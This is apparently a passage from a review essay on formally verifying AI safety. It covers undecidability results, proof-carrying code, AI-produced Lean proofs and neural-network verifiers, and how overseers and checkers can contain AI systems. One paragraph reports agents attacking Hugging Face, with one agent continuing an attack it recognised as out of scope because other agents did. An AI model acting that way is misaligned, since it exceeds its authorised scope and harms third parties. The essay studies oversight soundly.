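The proof is correct, but the paper's title overstates the result. A procedure that blocks every run it cannot show to be harmless prevents all the harm, but it also blocks some harmless runs, so it does not count as containment under this definition. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, also regards powerful AI systems as uncontainable, but notes that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result "only for arbitrary programs".

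The proof also concerns prediction, but an operator can sometimes intervene without predicting anything. In the example, the operator could let T run indefinitely and block the call to HarmHumans if T ever makes it. This works only if the operator can recognise the harmful step when it happens. Opening a valve might be harmless or fatal depending on what happens an hour later, in which case the operator has to predict again.

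Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods could bring the error rate arbitrarily close to zero, but never to zero. They note that people use smartphones every day without proof that no app will start a nuclear war. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but say that computability theory cannot settle this.

### Every configuration and every update

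Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, tries to answer the objection that real machines are finite. His argument distinguishes two kinds of undecidable problem. If a program stops, anyone can confirm this by running it for long enough, but if it never stops, running it will never prove that. The class RE contains the problems whose "yes" answers a search will eventually confirm, and co-RE contains those whose "no" answers it will eventually confirm. The two classes are like NP and coNP without the time limit, except that mathematicians have proved that RE and co-RE differ.

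His result for finite machines assumes that the specification is a sentence of first-order logic that must hold in every finite structure, however large. He treats these structures as possible hardware configurations. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that deciding whether such a sentence holds in all of them is co-RE-complete. The proof represents a program's run as a table of time steps and memory cells. A finite table that ends in "stop" exists exactly when the program stops.

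A developer who searched the configurations in order of size would eventually find one that violates the specification, if one exists. No procedure can confirm in every case that none exists. But no developer needs a system to be safe on every possible finite computer, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can settle the question for any single finite structure.

He argues that this search is intractable too, because checking a single structure is PSPACE-hard. This assumes that the specification needs a logic in which a formula can apply a rule repeatedly until the result stops changing. He asserts, without proof, that general alignment specifications need such a logic. He also claims that, if P ≠ PSPACE, some specifications have no checking method faster than exponential time. That does not follow, because P ≠ PSPACE would rule out only polynomial-time methods. A method that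 took about n raised to the power log n steps would be slower than any polynomial-time method but far faster than one that took 2ⁿ steps.

PSPACE-hardness also does not always prevent verification in practice. Großmann points out that checking a finite system against rules in linear temporal logic, such as "a request always gets a reply", is PSPACE-complete. Yet engineers have used formal verification of this general kind for train scheduling, as Alfonseca and colleagues mention.

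Gumbau Mezquita's other main theorem concerns systems that rewrite their own code. Under certain assumptions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether an update leaves its safety status unchanged. The update rule, which turns each version of a program into the next, must depend only on what the program computes, and it must make at least one safe program unsafe. A program that never answers must count as unsafe both before and after the update. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "has the same status after the update".

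He concludes that even if a developer knows the current version is safe, no algorithm can decide whether the next one will be. His own example is a counterexample. In it, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the update makes it answer only the input 0. The update therefore makes every safe program unsafe, so a developer who knows that the current version is safe can tell that the next one will not be. The only undecidable question is whether the current version is safe.

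The conclusion holds for some other update rules. Suppose a program is safe if it answers "no" to question 1, and the update makes it answer question 1 the way it now answers question 2. Knowing that the current version is safe doesn't help determine whether the updated version is safe, because the current version could do anything on question 2.

Gumbau Mezquita also claims that developers can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. But a car's controller could rewrite its speed-selection rule every night for ever and still never exceed 30, if each choice passed through a cap that no update could alter. He partly concedes this by saying that his theorem may not apply if developers allow only a small, fixed set of changes.

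Finally, he extends the argument to AI systems that supervise other AI systems, including debate. He argues that a supervisor weaker than the system can miss violations, while an equally capable one needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. But his proof about weak supervisors assumes that they check behaviour only on a finite list of inputs that anyone can work out beforehand. His strongest version uses a program that behaves well on that list and badly everywhere else, so a few random tests would probably expose it. A judge in a debate also only has to settle one answer, without certifying everything the debaters might ever do.

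### Certifying complicated cases

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) claims that there is a limit on verification that applies even to single decisions. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because shorter programs are too few to print more than a tiny fraction of such records.

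Hasan encodes a situation, the AI system's decision and the policy it must follow as one string x. His verifier is a fixed proof system that proves only true statements and whose proofs a computer can list one by one. It must be able to express "x complies with the policy" and "the complexity of x is greater than n". He also assumes that, for infinitely many lengths, at least a fixed fraction of the strings of that length comply, so some compliant strings are very complex. He proves that, for large enough n, the verifier cannot prove any statement of the form "x complies and its complexity is greater than n".

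To see why, imagine a program that searches through the proofs until it finds a proof of such a statement, then prints the x in that statement. The program needs only the rules of the proof system and the number n. Suppose the rules and the search take 10,000 bits, and n is a million, which takes another 20 bits to write. If the search succeeded, a program of about 10,020 bits would print a string that supposedly needs more than a million bits. The statement would be false, but the system proves only true ones, so the search can never succeed. Gregory Chaitin published this argument in 1974, without the clause about compliance.

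Hasan then concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above any given complexity. But the argument shows only that the system cannot prove that x is complex, and it may still be able to prove that x complies. Suppose the policy is to drive no faster than 30, and the record contains a million-bit camera image and a decision to drive at 25. However random the image is, the checker only needs to read the speed. More generally, if a program can test for compliance with a policy, its run on a compliant x can serve as the proof that x complies.

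Hasan's remedy is to attach a proof of compliance to each decision. If his conclusion were right, a fixed checker would have to reject some of the cases the remedy is meant for. His theorem limits what can be proved about complexity and has little bearing on safety.

### From all programs to one program

A question about programs is undecidable if no single method answers it correctly for every program. For one program and one input, the answer to "does it stop?" is either yes or no, and a program that prints the right word is correct. The overseer still has to find out which word is right, and Turing's theorem does not show that this is impossible for any particular program.

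Rice's theorem applies to adding numbers as much as to alignment. For example, a program could return *a* + *b* − 1 if some other program *T* stops within *a* steps, and *a* + *b* otherwise. It adds correctly on all inputs exactly when *T* never stops, which may be impossible to determine. Engineers who make calculators don't need to classify such programs, because they write one program that adds, in a way that makes it clear why it works.

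Alfonseca and colleagues describe a problem that is undecidable in general but can be solved in some cases. A busy beaver is a very simple program, with n internal states and a blank memory, that writes as many symbols as possible before it stops. No algorithm can recognise busy beavers for every n, and the methods needed must become more complex without limit as n grows. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, mathematicians knew the answer only for n below 5. The best five-state program they had found ran for 47,176,870 steps, and they had been unable to analyse about 40 others. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof, which confirmed that this program is a busy beaver.

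Some individual programs do behave in ways that a particular proof system cannot prove. One example is the program from Christiano's reply to Wentworth, which searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic. If the axioms are consistent, the program runs for ever, but Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that those axioms cannot prove that it does. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026), Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues use results by Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable ways. But a programming language's expressive power alone does not show that a given program in it is hard to analyse, because a language that can express undecidable behaviour can also express a program that prints "hello".

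Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, recommend that designers start with a few components that provably have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, similarly propose using only systems with safety proofs.

In one design that Melo and colleagues describe, a second program, the judge, inspects each of the model's outputs and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. If the model and the judge always finish, the combined system never produces an output that the judge rejects, however complicated the model is. The difficulty is writing a judge that rejects the right outputs.

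A checker can also answer "don't know", and an overseer can refuse to deploy any system the checker does not clear. The overseer will then reject some good systems, just as the cautious checker that accepted only programs without loops rejected some good programs.

### Finite memory and guaranteed stopping

Real computers have limited memory. With M bits, a computer can be in at most 2ᴹ states, so if it runs for more steps than that without stopping or receiving new input, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. Halting is therefore decidable for real machines, but often only in theory. Melo and colleagues point out that one megabit of memory allows 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ states, and suggest that designers aim for closer to 2⁸⁰. Even then, a million computers that each checked a billion states a second would need about 38 years to check them all.

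Melo and colleagues add that verifying a finite computer takes a much larger one, which would itself need verifying, and so on. This overstates the memory required. A checker that replays a run needs only about twice the memory of the original machine, and the main constraint is time.

They also claim that guaranteeing that a system stops makes its other properties decidable. This is true only if the length of its inputs is limited, because a checker can then try them all. The strange adding program always stops, but no algorithm can decide in general whether programs like it always add correctly. For its properties to be decidable, an AI system therefore needs a limit on its input as well as on its running time. Language models have an input limit, which is why the earlier results for texts of limited length put the search for a failure in NP.

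### Agents that run other programs

Undecidability can still be a problem when an overseer faces only one program, because a single program can run all the others. Suppose a company has an AI agent that can execute code, and a user asks it to run a script and then delete the customer database. The agent is fixed, but the script could be any program, and the database survives only if the script never stops. If the script could use unlimited memory, no algorithm could predict for every request whether the agent would delete the database.

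Melo and colleagues note that a language model normally stops after a fixed number of steps, but that this is no longer guaranteed when developers run it in a loop as an agent. The most autonomous agents can also write and run their own code. Limiting the total number of steps makes their behaviour decidable again, but checking every possibility is still infeasible if the limit is high enough for useful work.

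Melo and colleagues also suggest giving the system an objective with a penalty that grows over time, so that it eventually prefers to stop. This works only if the system actually pursues that objective, which an overseer would want to verify. An external counter that cuts the system off does not depend on the system's objectives.

Restricting agents to programs with safety proofs could make them much less useful. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that formal verification works only for narrow classes of programs and inputs, and that problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change require systems that can run any program and take the state of the world as input. Gumbau Mezquita adds that an agent that had to prove each action safe could not take safe actions whose proofs were too long.

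This is the strongest form of the pessimistic case, but it conflates what an agent may compute with what it may do. The company can let its agent run any script and still deny it permission to delete the database. A proof that the permission system works would cover every script, including those nobody can analyse.

Permissions have to work in practice. Großmann cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but suggested continuing because other agents were doing it. Recognising this action as forbidden did not require solving an undecidable problem, but the agents needed a barrier that would stop them.

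No checker can take an arbitrary agent and always determine correctly whether it is safe, and nobody can predict everything an agent will do if it runs any code it receives. Restricting an agent's permissions helps most when the forbidden action is easy to recognise, such as deleting a database. It helps much less when the agent must never mislead its users, because the agent has to send messages to do its job, and whether a message misleads depends on what the reader already believes.

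## The view that AI systems should come with proofs

A company can let an agent run any script if it can rely on permissions to keep the script away from the customer database. Someone has to show that the permissions work, and supporters of provable safety think the supplier should do this, both for permissions and for AI systems in general. The supplier chose the design, knows why it should be safe, and has the computing power to search for a proof. The overseer only has to check the proof, and can reject any system that comes without one.

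The hardness theorems do not rule out requiring AI systems to come with safety proofs, because the supplier needs only one safe system and can choose a design whose safety has a short proof.

### Proof-carrying code

George Necula and Peter Lee put the idea into practice in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996). They wanted the kernel of an operating system, its most privileged part, to run code from strangers. Their examples were packet filters, small programs that decide which pieces of network traffic an application receives. Filters run fastest inside the kernel, but a faulty one could do a lot of damage there. Their method, proof-carrying code, works like this:

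1. The kernel's designers publish a safety policy, for example that a filter may read only the packet in front of it.
2. The supplier sends a filter together with a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The kernel goes through the filter's instructions and works out a logical formula that is true only if the filter obeys the policy.
4. The kernel checks that the supplier's proof establishes this formula, and runs the filter only if it does.

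Suppose a filter reads the fortieth byte of a packet. The formula then includes the condition that the packet has at least 40 bytes whenever the filter reaches that instruction. If the filter has already rejected shorter packets, the proof of this condition is very short.

The kernel does not have to trust the supplier or the supplier's tools. If someone alters the filter in transit, the kernel rejects it unless the proof still shows that the altered filter satisfies the policy.

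Necula and Lee found that checking took 1 to 3 milliseconds per filter. The filters then ran without further checks, and faster than filters made safe by other methods. The main practical difficulty was producing the proofs. The policy also did not require a filter to make sensible choices, so one that threw away every packet could have passed.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues extended this approach to AI systems that act in the world in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They argue that such a system should come with a quantitative safety guarantee, which requires three components:

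- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof certificate that the system meets the specification if the world model is right

Suppose an AI system controls the gates of a dam. The world model describes how rain, inflow and the position of the gates change the water level, and how uncertain each of these is. The specification might be that the chance of water flowing over the top in any year stays below one in a million. The certificate proves that, in the model, this controller keeps the chance below that limit.

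The model can allow for a range of inflows rather than predict the exact one, and the proof must then work for every inflow in that range. But if the model leaves out landslides, the certificate gives no protection against one that pushes the reservoir's water over the dam.

Proving anything about a large neural network is still difficult. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro suggest using the network only to discover a good method. Other AI tools would then extract the method and rewrite it as an ordinary program, which developers would verify and deploy. In 2024 a team that included Tegmark used this approach to convert small recurrent networks into Python code, succeeding on 32 of 62 simple algorithmic tasks. Nobody knows how to do this for everything a large language model has learned.

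### Models that prove their own answers

Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum proposed a version for single answers in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024). Their self-proving model gives an answer and then proves it correct to a fixed checker through an interactive proof.

The definition combines an average-case requirement with a worst-case one. On inputs drawn from a stated distribution, the model must, with probability at least β, give an answer and a proof that the checker accepts. The checker must be sound on every input and against every model. Training can raise β, but soundness depends only on the checker, so it can be proved before any model exists.

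The researchers tested this on greatest common divisors. For 84 and 30, the model should answer 6 and supply the integers −1 and 3. The checker confirms that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides this sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. A model that answered 3 could not supply integers that produce 3, because adding multiples of 84 and 30 always gives a multiple of 6.

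A small transformer with 6.3 million parameters learned to give the right answer 99.8 per cent of the time, but without a proof. The researchers then trained models to prove their answers as well:

| Training method | Right answers | Answers proved to the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating records of successful exchanges with the checker | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, followed by reinforcement learning that rewards proofs the checker accepts | 98.9% | 78.3% |
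| Imitating records that also include the intermediate steps of the calculation | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Most of the failures were therefore right answers that the model could not prove. Rejecting them does little harm if an overseer has another way to get the answer. For this problem, Euclid's algorithm quickly finds the divisor and both extra numbers. The approach would be more valuable for problems without a fast algorithm, but someone must first write a sound checker for the problem, and nobody can write one for a claim such as "this is good legal advice".

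### From compilers to Signal

By 2026 AI systems had greatly reduced the work of producing proofs, at least for software. Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Claude to help verify the borrow checker of Move, a programming language for smart contracts. The borrow checker rejects programs that handle references to data unsafely. According to Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, the verification took him 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, but new proof strategies still required human insight.

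Coding agents also translated CompCert into Lean in six weeks (*CompCert4Lean*, 2026). CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that it preserves the meaning of the programs it compiles. Translating an existing proof is easier than finding a new one, but it used to be slow, skilled work too.

In *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had used AlphaProof Code, a group of AI agents, to verify cryptographic code from libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. They worked on the compiled program, so the proof does not depend on the compiler being free of errors.

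According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), researchers and AI models together translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. Agents then wrote the proofs, and Lean checked them. Other agents flagged about 1 per cent of the codebase for a second look by a person.

Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports 1.2 million lines of Lean for the reasoning about the protocol and another 5.3 million to connect it to the individual machine instructions. DeepMind's announcement mentions "over three million lines" of proof, perhaps because the two sources count different things.

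The project took four weeks. But EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that Lean could check the proofs only against about 26,000 lines that people had to trust. These lines, 0.4 per cent of the total, contain the security specifications and a description of how the processor behaves. An error in them could make the theorem worthless without making any proof fail.

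The team tested the specifications by putting two old bugs back into the code. For each bug, the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the code now violated a security theorem. This is good evidence that the specifications are strict enough to exclude those two bugs, but weaker evidence about bugs nobody has thought of.

The result is also narrower than a proof that Signal is secure. It covers a small program that uses libsignal to set up one-to-one conversations and exchange messages. The proof leaves out key generation, according to EconoTimes, and group chats, according to Clubic's *Et si l'IA pouvait prouver qu'un logiciel est sécurisé ?*. It also assumes that some cryptographic functions are secure without checking their code. As Tom's Hardware points out, the proof would probably not reveal code added to the app to copy messages after decryption.

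The agents also had earlier work to build on. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes how the company had helped Signal's developers build a verification pipeline for part of the same code.

### The Riemann Hypothesis in 17 million lines

Ten days later, a much more famous proof showed how little a checker has to understand. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a function linked to the prime numbers takes the value zero. The proof was a Lean library of 17 million lines. Mint (2026) reports that Alpöge had decided to present the complete argument before mastering all the mathematics around it.

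About a day later, Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's shared library of mathematics, certified that the statement and the proof were correct. They had run the proof through Lean's official kernel, the small program that checks each step, and through several independent checkers. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, have formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

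They also guarded against a dishonest supplier. A Lean file can contain programs, and *AXLE* (2026), which describes a set of tools for Lean, warns that such programs can make an invalid proof look valid. The communities therefore ran their checks on an exported record of the proof that contained no executable code.

The same arrangement could protect an overseer from an AI system that is trying to cheat. Nobody had to trust Claude or follow its reasoning, and a proof far too long for anyone to read took about a day to confirm.

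Some certificates are very large. In 2016 Heule and colleagues proved that if every whole number from 1 to 7,825 is coloured red or blue, some three of them that satisfy a² + b² = c² must have the same colour. Their proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. The numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured so that this doesn't happen, and a list of their 7,824 colours is enough to prove it.

According to *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (2026), researchers often do not publish certificates of this size. The link to a 68-gigabyte archive from the colouring proof no longer worked in August 2026. The paper presents a tool that checks each step as the solver produces it, so nobody has to store the whole proof. But anyone who doubts the result then has to run the solver again, when the main advantage of receiving a certificate is not having to do so.

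### The right proof of the wrong statement

A proof checker confirms that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Some mismatches are easy to prevent, such as when an AI system adds a convenient axiom or proves a weaker theorem under the original name. One of the tools in *AXLE* compares each proof with a separate file that contains the statement to be proved, and accepts only Lean's standard axioms. Someone still has to check that the statement in that file is the intended one.

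AI systems have already made mistakes in formalising what is to be proved. *Quantum Cryptography and Autoformalization in Lean* (2026) describes a project in which agents based on Claude and GPT had to formalise a protocol by which two parties, Alice and Bob, agree on a key. One version computed the key from both parties' secret strings, although neither party had access to both. A proof about this version would have concerned a protocol that nobody could carry out. Human researchers supervised the project, and its review process caught the error.

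*Aligning Information Theory and Formal Verification* (2026), which concerns the limits of data compression, describes a subtler case. The researchers wrote and checked the main definitions themselves before letting an AI system complete the proof. But they later found that, for the borderline case, the AI had used a weaker notion of achievability than they had used elsewhere.

Nobody has good figures on how often this happens. In a small audit for *Beyond Correctness* (2026), the first author compared seven successful formalisations with the original statements and found that three did not match. One left a central definition blank, one covered only half of an equivalence, and one made the probabilities trivial. All three came from a comparison group of articles chosen without first trying the model on them, so the sample is weak evidence about other models.

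People make such mistakes too. Thomas Hales's project to formalise his proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack equal balls, is one of the most careful ever undertaken. Its bound on density inside a large sphere contains an error term with a constant c. In 2017, Scharf noticed that Hales had proved only that every arrangement of balls has some suitable c. The intended statement was that a single c works for all arrangements. The two statements differ only in the order of "for every arrangement" and "there is a c".

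### 218 definitions

In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) measured how much people still have to read once Lean has checked a proof. They studied ten mathematical results that OpenAI released on 1 August 2026, each with a complete Lean proof. Anyone who trusts Lean can skip the proofs, which take up 20.6 megabytes, and read only the statements, which take up 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1.

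The statements are short but hard to read. They contain 218 definitions that the model wrote itself instead of using ones from Mathlib, which many people have already examined. One result, about the difficulty of a problem on lattices, relies on 40 of these definitions, including the model's own versions of Turing machines and NP. A reader has to compare each definition with the usual meaning, and few people know both the subject and Lean well enough to do this. OpenAI describes the formalisation in its records as "agent-reviewed", so AI systems did the documented review, although people may have read the statements without recording it.

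One of the ten results led to a public dispute. Alain Connes had conjectured that certain infinite groups can always be recovered from an algebra built from them, and OpenAI's model produced purported counterexamples. Within a day, a critic objected that the model's groups did not meet one of the conjecture's conditions. A mathematician at OpenAI rejected the objection. Others found an apparent error in the objection, which they suspected a machine had written. Some people asked language models which side was right. Four weeks later, Kallel and El Louadi could find no specialist who had publicly said what the 223-line statement means.

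They conclude that Lean cannot settle such a dispute, but their own account suggests it can settle this objection. They report that the formal statement includes the disputed condition and defines it in the standard way. If so, Lean has already checked that the groups meet it. A specialist would still need to confirm the other definitions in the file, such as that of the algebra.

Later evidence has favoured OpenAI. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reviewed 18 assessments of the ten results in September and found no confirmed error in any main result. Only one of the 18 concerned Connes's conjecture, but a mathematician named Zhou, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, had separately found two groups that refute it. Nobody has independently reproduced OpenAI's stronger claim of an infinite family of such groups.

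The audit also shows that human readers can make mistakes. One assessor reported an error in a formula for the probability of failure. Software had dropped a bar over a symbol when it extracted the text from the PDF, which turned the formula into one for the probability of success. The assessor later withdrew the objection.

The Riemann proof was far longer than OpenAI's ten proofs, but its statement took only a day to certify, probably because Mathlib already had a definition of the function in question and a short formal version of the hypothesis. Kallel and El Louadi recommend using such shared definitions wherever they exist, even if the statement files become longer.

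They also argue that no tool could close the gap between a formal statement and its intended meaning, for a reason they take from James Fetzer's 1988 criticism of program verification. A machine can compare a formal statement with an informal question only if someone first writes the question formally. Someone must then ask whether the formal version of the question is right, and so on, until a person simply judges that a formula means what it should.

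The argument implies that human judgement is needed somewhere, but not that people must judge without help. A mismatch often has a short certificate. Once someone points out that Alice does not have Bob's string, anyone can see that the protocol is wrong. AI agents can look for such cases for people to confirm, much as a debater points to a misplaced comma. But the statement may still be wrong even if the agents find nothing.

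People can also make it harder for a statement to change unnoticed. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) proposes that an audit start by recording the claim in its author's own words, and that an AI system may not alter it afterwards without permission. Under this proposal, a changed statement is worse than a missing proof, because readers would mistake the result for an answer to the original question.

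### Which behaviours people can specify

Some useful specifications fit on a few lines. The presentation *signal shot pre launch* gives an example from a project in which an AI system rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved it correct. The theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gigabyte returns the original. It does not require the compressed file to be smaller, so a program that stored the data unchanged could satisfy a theorem of the same form.

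The Signal team put most of its effort into specifications, even though cryptographers have spent decades making terms such as "confidential" precise. Tom's Hardware quotes the researchers as writing, "Once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove." *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026) describes a similar division of labour for C libraries. AI agents built the proofs, but a person specified the interfaces, the permitted inputs and the outside assumptions. One assumption, for a digital signature scheme, was that the program would produce a signature before an internal counter ran out of values.

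For AI systems, people have had most success in specifying what happens around the model. *PerMIT* (2026) concerns agents that keep a long-term memory, which an attacker may try to corrupt. One of its theorems, proved in Lean, compares two runs of the same agent under different attacks. If the transcripts meet a certain condition, both runs carry out the same operations, give the same replies and end with the same protected data. The theorem holds whatever strategy the agent follows, so nobody has to analyse the language model. It covers a single user, and PerMIT's designers have not yet proved the version for many users in Lean. They also found and corrected errors in their own specification while formalising it.

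People can also specify that a company ran the model it promised, and not a cheaper one. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a protocol for proving this to customers. Parts of its security argument, including the soundness of the sum-check protocol, were checked in Lean. The proof a customer receives covers only the calculation, so a model can give bad advice and still come with a valid proof.

The behaviours that worry people most, such as deception, are much harder to specify. A developer could require every figure in a report to appear in one of the sources it cites, and a program could check this. But a report can contain only accurate figures and still mislead readers by leaving out the ones that matter. A stricter rule might require every relevant figure to be included, but then someone has to define "relevant".

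### Critics of provable safety

Critics object that proofs are about mathematical objects, whereas harm happens in the physical world. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the most serious threats are too complex to model, and that even with a good model, nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough. A proof would then cover at best a rough approximation of what the system does.

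Dalrymple and colleagues agree that a guarantee is only as reliable as its world model. Supporters reply that engineers already use simplified models to design bridges and aircraft, and add safety margins to allow for errors. They also suggest monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a simpler controller if the world stops behaving as the model predicts.

This is a good reply for a dam, because engineers understand how water behaves and can measure its level. It is much less convincing for a system that advises millions of people, because nobody has a reliable model of how they will act on its advice.

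Another objection is that a shortage of experts will replace the shortage of proofs. Kallel and El Louadi argue that AI systems can produce certified claims ever more easily, while the number of people able to check what the claims mean hardly grows. Their evidence is two cases from one company, but the experience with Signal also supports their argument.

On the other hand, people can reuse a specification once they have checked it. For instance, a description of how a processor behaves can be used for every program that runs on that processor. DeepMind has published its specifications and proofs. Kohli and Chaudhuri hope to extend the method to medical devices and power grids, but Chaudhuri says there is "a long distance to go" before it can cover all software, according to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption*.

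Critics can also point out that none of these results from 2026 proves a large neural network safe. People designed compilers and encryption libraries in parts, and a proof can follow the purpose of each part, but a trained network has no such design.

Supporters can answer that the network often does not need a proof. Nobody has proved anything comparable about the Gemini agents that worked on Signal, and any of them could have made mistakes or tried to cheat, but Lean would still have rejected an invalid proof. This works because the agents were producing a proof, which does nothing until someone accepts it. When an agent sends emails or moves money, its actions take effect immediately, so a checker has to approve each one beforehand, and someone has to specify which actions it should approve.

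## How much worst-case hardness matters in practice

An NP-hardness theorem concerns the hardest inputs of each size, which may never come up in practice. Lance Fortnow's *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025) describes how attitudes to NP-completeness have changed. In a cartoon from a 1979 textbook, an employee who cannot solve an NP-complete problem tells his boss that a crowd of famous computer scientists could not solve it either. The lesson was to give up, but Fortnow now calls NP-completeness "a starting point to try other approaches", because software can often solve or closely approximate practical cases of satisfiability, route planning and similar problems.

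This is reassuring for AI to the extent that checking a trained network resembles these practical cases rather than the hard ones.

### How SAT solvers avoid most of the search

Engineers who check chip designs and software use SAT solvers on formulas with hundreds of thousands, sometimes millions, of variables. The solvers guess the value of one variable at a time and work out which other values each guess forces. Suppose a solver guesses that A and B are true in the four-clause formula with variables A to D. The clause (not A or not B or D) then forces D to be true, and (not B or not C or not D) forces C to be false. These values satisfy the formula, and the solver had to guess only two of them.

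Solvers also learn from contradictions. In the formula with all eight three-literal clauses on the variables A, B and C, making A and B true forces C to be both true and false. The solver traces the contradiction back to its two guesses and adds a new clause, (not A or not B), so that it never tries that pair again. In a 100-variable formula containing those eight clauses, the new clause would rule out 2⁹⁸ assignments.

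This works well on industrial formulas. Nobody has fully explained why, but it is probably because the formulas describe designs made of loosely connected parts, so a contradiction often involves only a few variables.

Some much smaller formulas defeat the same method. A formula that says 50 pigeons can sit in 49 holes, one to a hole, needs only 2,450 variables. Anyone can see that it has no solution, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that refutations of the kind these solvers construct grow exponentially with the number of pigeons. A solver that can also count has no trouble with it. Formulas that encode the breaking of a modern cipher are harder still, because cryptographers designed the cipher to resist every known method. (Whether the algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis overtake ordinary solvers at any usable size is a separate question.)

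### Bounding the output of a two-unit network

Programs that verify neural networks also try to avoid most of the search. They use bound propagation, which calculates limits on each layer's output and uses them to calculate limits for the next layer.

Take a network with two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1. Unit P computes ReLU(x + y), unit Q computes ReLU(x − y), and the output is P − Q. Suppose the specification requires the output never to fall below −¼. A verifier could proceed like this:

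1. **Intervals.** The sum x + y lies between 0 and 2, so P does too. The difference x − y lies between −1 and 1, so Q lies between 0 and 1. The output is therefore at least 0 − 1 = −1, which does not prove the property.
2. **Straight lines.** The interval calculation ignores the fact that P and Q share their inputs. P is 0 only when x and y are both 0, and then Q is 0 as well. To keep track of this, the verifier uses the fact that ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2 when z lies between −1 and 1. The output is then at least x + y − (x − y + 1)/2, which simplifies to x/2 + 3y/2 − ½. This is never below −½, which is better but still not enough.
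3. **Splitting.** Q is unstable, meaning that its total can be positive or negative, so the verifier considers each case separately. If x is at most y, Q is 0 and the output is x + y. If x is greater than y, Q is x − y and the output is 2y. Neither can be negative, so the property holds.

P needs no splitting because its total is never negative. If the specification had required the output never to exceed 1, running the network on x = y = 1 would have produced 2, which is a counterexample. Verifiers usually look for counterexamples before they attempt a proof. A common method starts from a random input and changes it step by step in whichever direction brings the output closer to a violation.

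A network with k unstable units could require 2ᵏ cases, so the number of unstable units matters more than the total number. If the specification covers only tiny changes to one image, most units may be stable. The verifier also calculates new bounds after every split and drops any case in which those bounds already prove the property. This is branch and bound, the method that established the shortest tour of Sweden. Some verifiers also add cutting planes.

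### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers compare these programs every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The main track had 3,373 questions about 467 networks, and the average time limit for each set of questions ranged from about 20 seconds to 20 minutes. Each program ran on a single rented cloud machine.

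Many questions are about whether small changes to an image, within a fixed limit for each pixel, can change the network's label for it. Others concern controllers, power grids or aircraft maintenance.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 questions (93.8 per cent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 with no wrong answers. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

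The overall figure combines very different results:

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ten rules about the advice given to aircraft | 186 of 186 |
| Networks built from 3-SAT formulas | 100 to 35,000 | The formula has no solution | 100 of 100 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values leave the label the same | 18 of 18 |
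| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing every pixel by up to 1/255 of its range leaves the label the same | 123 of 200 |
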